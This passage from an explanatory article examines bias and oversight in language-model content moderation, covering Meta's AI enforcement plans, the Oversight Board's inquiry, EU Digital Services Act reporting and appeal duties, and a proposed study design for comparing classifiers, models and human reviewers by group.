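It also said that the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier coverage was about 80 languages.

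None of these results concerns hate speech or compares groups. A scam usually has a recognisable aim, such as stealing a password, whereas a slur may be friendly or abusive depending on the speaker. Success against scams is therefore weak evidence about bias in toxicity classification. A system's coverage of a language also doesn't show how accurate it is in that language, as Llama Guard 3's results in Igbo illustrate.

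Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that people will still write the rules, evaluate the systems and make the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts. It also says that the company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only after it consistently beats current methods. This rule is sensible, but a system could meet it on average while doing worse for one group. For example, if 5% of posts were written in AAE, errors could fall from 10% to 6% overall while rising from 15% to 25% on those posts. Meta says it checks for fairness, so it could publish the results by group.

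### The Oversight Board's inquiry

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, opened an inquiry into language-model moderation on 1 October 2026. It will produce guidance for the whole industry. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists these potential benefits and risks:

| Potential benefits | Risks |
|---|---|
| Fewer wrongful removals | Built-in biases |
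| Better explanations for users | Hallucinations, or invented information |
| Finding violations at a scale beyond older classifiers and human review | Trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language |
| Less psychological harm to reviewers | Doubts about protecting human rights in a crisis |
| Better moderation in languages with little training data | |

The board has asked the public how language models compare with existing classifiers and human reviewers, when cases should go to a person, and how to audit the systems. One reply, from the advocacy group CyberWell (2026), focuses on missed antisemitism. It describes an Instagram video celebrating the Holocaust that used a juice box emoji to stand for Jews, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A group representing people whose posts are wrongly removed would probably emphasise wrongful removals instead, and the board will need evidence on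 both kinds of error.

The board also has early, confidential access to Meta's system. That should make its advice better informed, but outsiders can't check conclusions that rest on confidential data. In March, the board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, urged Meta in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* to publish its test results, including how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

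### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users some protection whether a person or a model made the decision. The legal text published by the Council of the EU sets out four main duties.

| Duty | What the service must do |
|---|---|
| Explanation (Article 17) | Tell the affected user which rule or law the post broke and why, whether automation played a part, and how to challenge the decision |
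| Appeal (Article 20) | Accept free complaints for at least six months, and decide them under the supervision of qualified staff, "not solely on the basis of automated means" |
| Outside dispute settlement (Article 21) | Take part in good faith if the user goes to a certified independent body, whose decisions are not binding |
| Error reporting (Articles 15 and 42) | Publish indicators of accuracy and the possible error rate at least once a year |

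The largest platforms must report every six months and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. Small companies are exempt from the duties on appeals, disputes and error reporting unless their platforms are very large.

People who report a post can also appeal, so the law covers missed abuse as well as wrongful removals. But these rights apply to decisions about users' content on a service, and don't help a blogger whose page an AI company's filter deletes from its training data. The reporting duties don't require error rates by the group mentioned or the author's dialect, so a platform can comply fully without revealing the kind of bias that audits test for.

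"Accuracy", the share of correct decisions, is also a poor measure. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) pointed out that it is unsuitable when violations are rare, and that the law doesn't specify the correct answers to compare decisions with. The European Commission's newer reporting template also includes precision and recall. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the first reports to use it, which cover the second half of 2025, in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 but a recall of 0.52, so by its own figures its automated systems missed nearly half of the violations. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.99 and a recall of 0.0015 for users' content.

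Those figures cover all kinds of violations, and the platforms may have calculated them differently. Only Facebook and Instagram reported results for all 24 official languages. X covered seven, and TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead.

Successful appeals provide another check. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, shows that they set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. If a platform promises an error rate of at most 3% but reverses 47,000 of one million removals on appeal, and those reversals were justified, then at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, which is more than it promised. This holds however few people appeal, because uncontested mistakes can only raise the total.

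The Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to set such a target in advance. It also lets them calculate accuracy from appeals, and a platform that does so can make its classifier look more accurate by rejecting more appeals. Users have contested about 165 million decisions under the law, according to Commission figures cited by Agarwal and colleagues, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. The 30% isn't an overall error rate, because people choose which decisions to contest.

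Appeals are even less reliable for comparing groups, and the paper warns against using its method to measure discrimination. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts by each of two groups. If the first group appeals 40% of its removals, the second appeals 10%, and every appeal succeeds, the platform will record 400 mistakes against the first group and 100 against the second.

### Whether language models are already fairer

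A biased language model may still be better than what it replaces. The recent models that Wang and Song tested largely avoid Perspective's errors on simple sentences that name a group, and Gemini 3.5 did better than Bluesky's moderation system on random posts. A model can also apply a long policy to every post, whereas a tired or hurried reviewer may rely on first impressions. Human reviewers aren't a neutral standard, since older classifiers learned to penalise AAE from biased human labels.

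This is a good argument against rejecting language models merely because they make biased errors, but it doesn't show that they are fairer overall. The clearest improvement is on short template sentences, while bias against AAE and errors on counter-speech persist in recent models. A single model can also repeat the same mistakes across a whole platform, whereas different reviewers may make different ones.

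A direct comparison would give the same recent posts to an older classifier, a current language model and human reviewers working at their normal speed. People from the affected groups would provide the reference labels, with enough time and the surrounding conversation to judge each post. The researchers would set the thresholds so that both automated systems flagged the same share of posts as the reviewers. Otherwise, a system could appear fairer to harmless speech only because it flagged fewer posts. They would then compare false positives and false negatives for each group, dialect and language.

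The test would need to be large. To measure a false positive rate of 10% to within two percentage points, the researchers would need this many harmless posts for each group:

n = 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.02² ≈ 860

Finding 860 hateful posts is harder. At the 0.29% rate that Tonneau and colleagues measured on Twitter, it would require a random sample of about 300,000 posts, before dividing the hateful ones by target. The researchers could reduce the work by labelling a larger share of the posts that at least one system or reviewer flagged, along with a random sample of the rest, and weighting the results to match the real feed. Platforms already have the posts and the reviewers' decisions, so Meta could run this comparison before it replaces more of its contractors.
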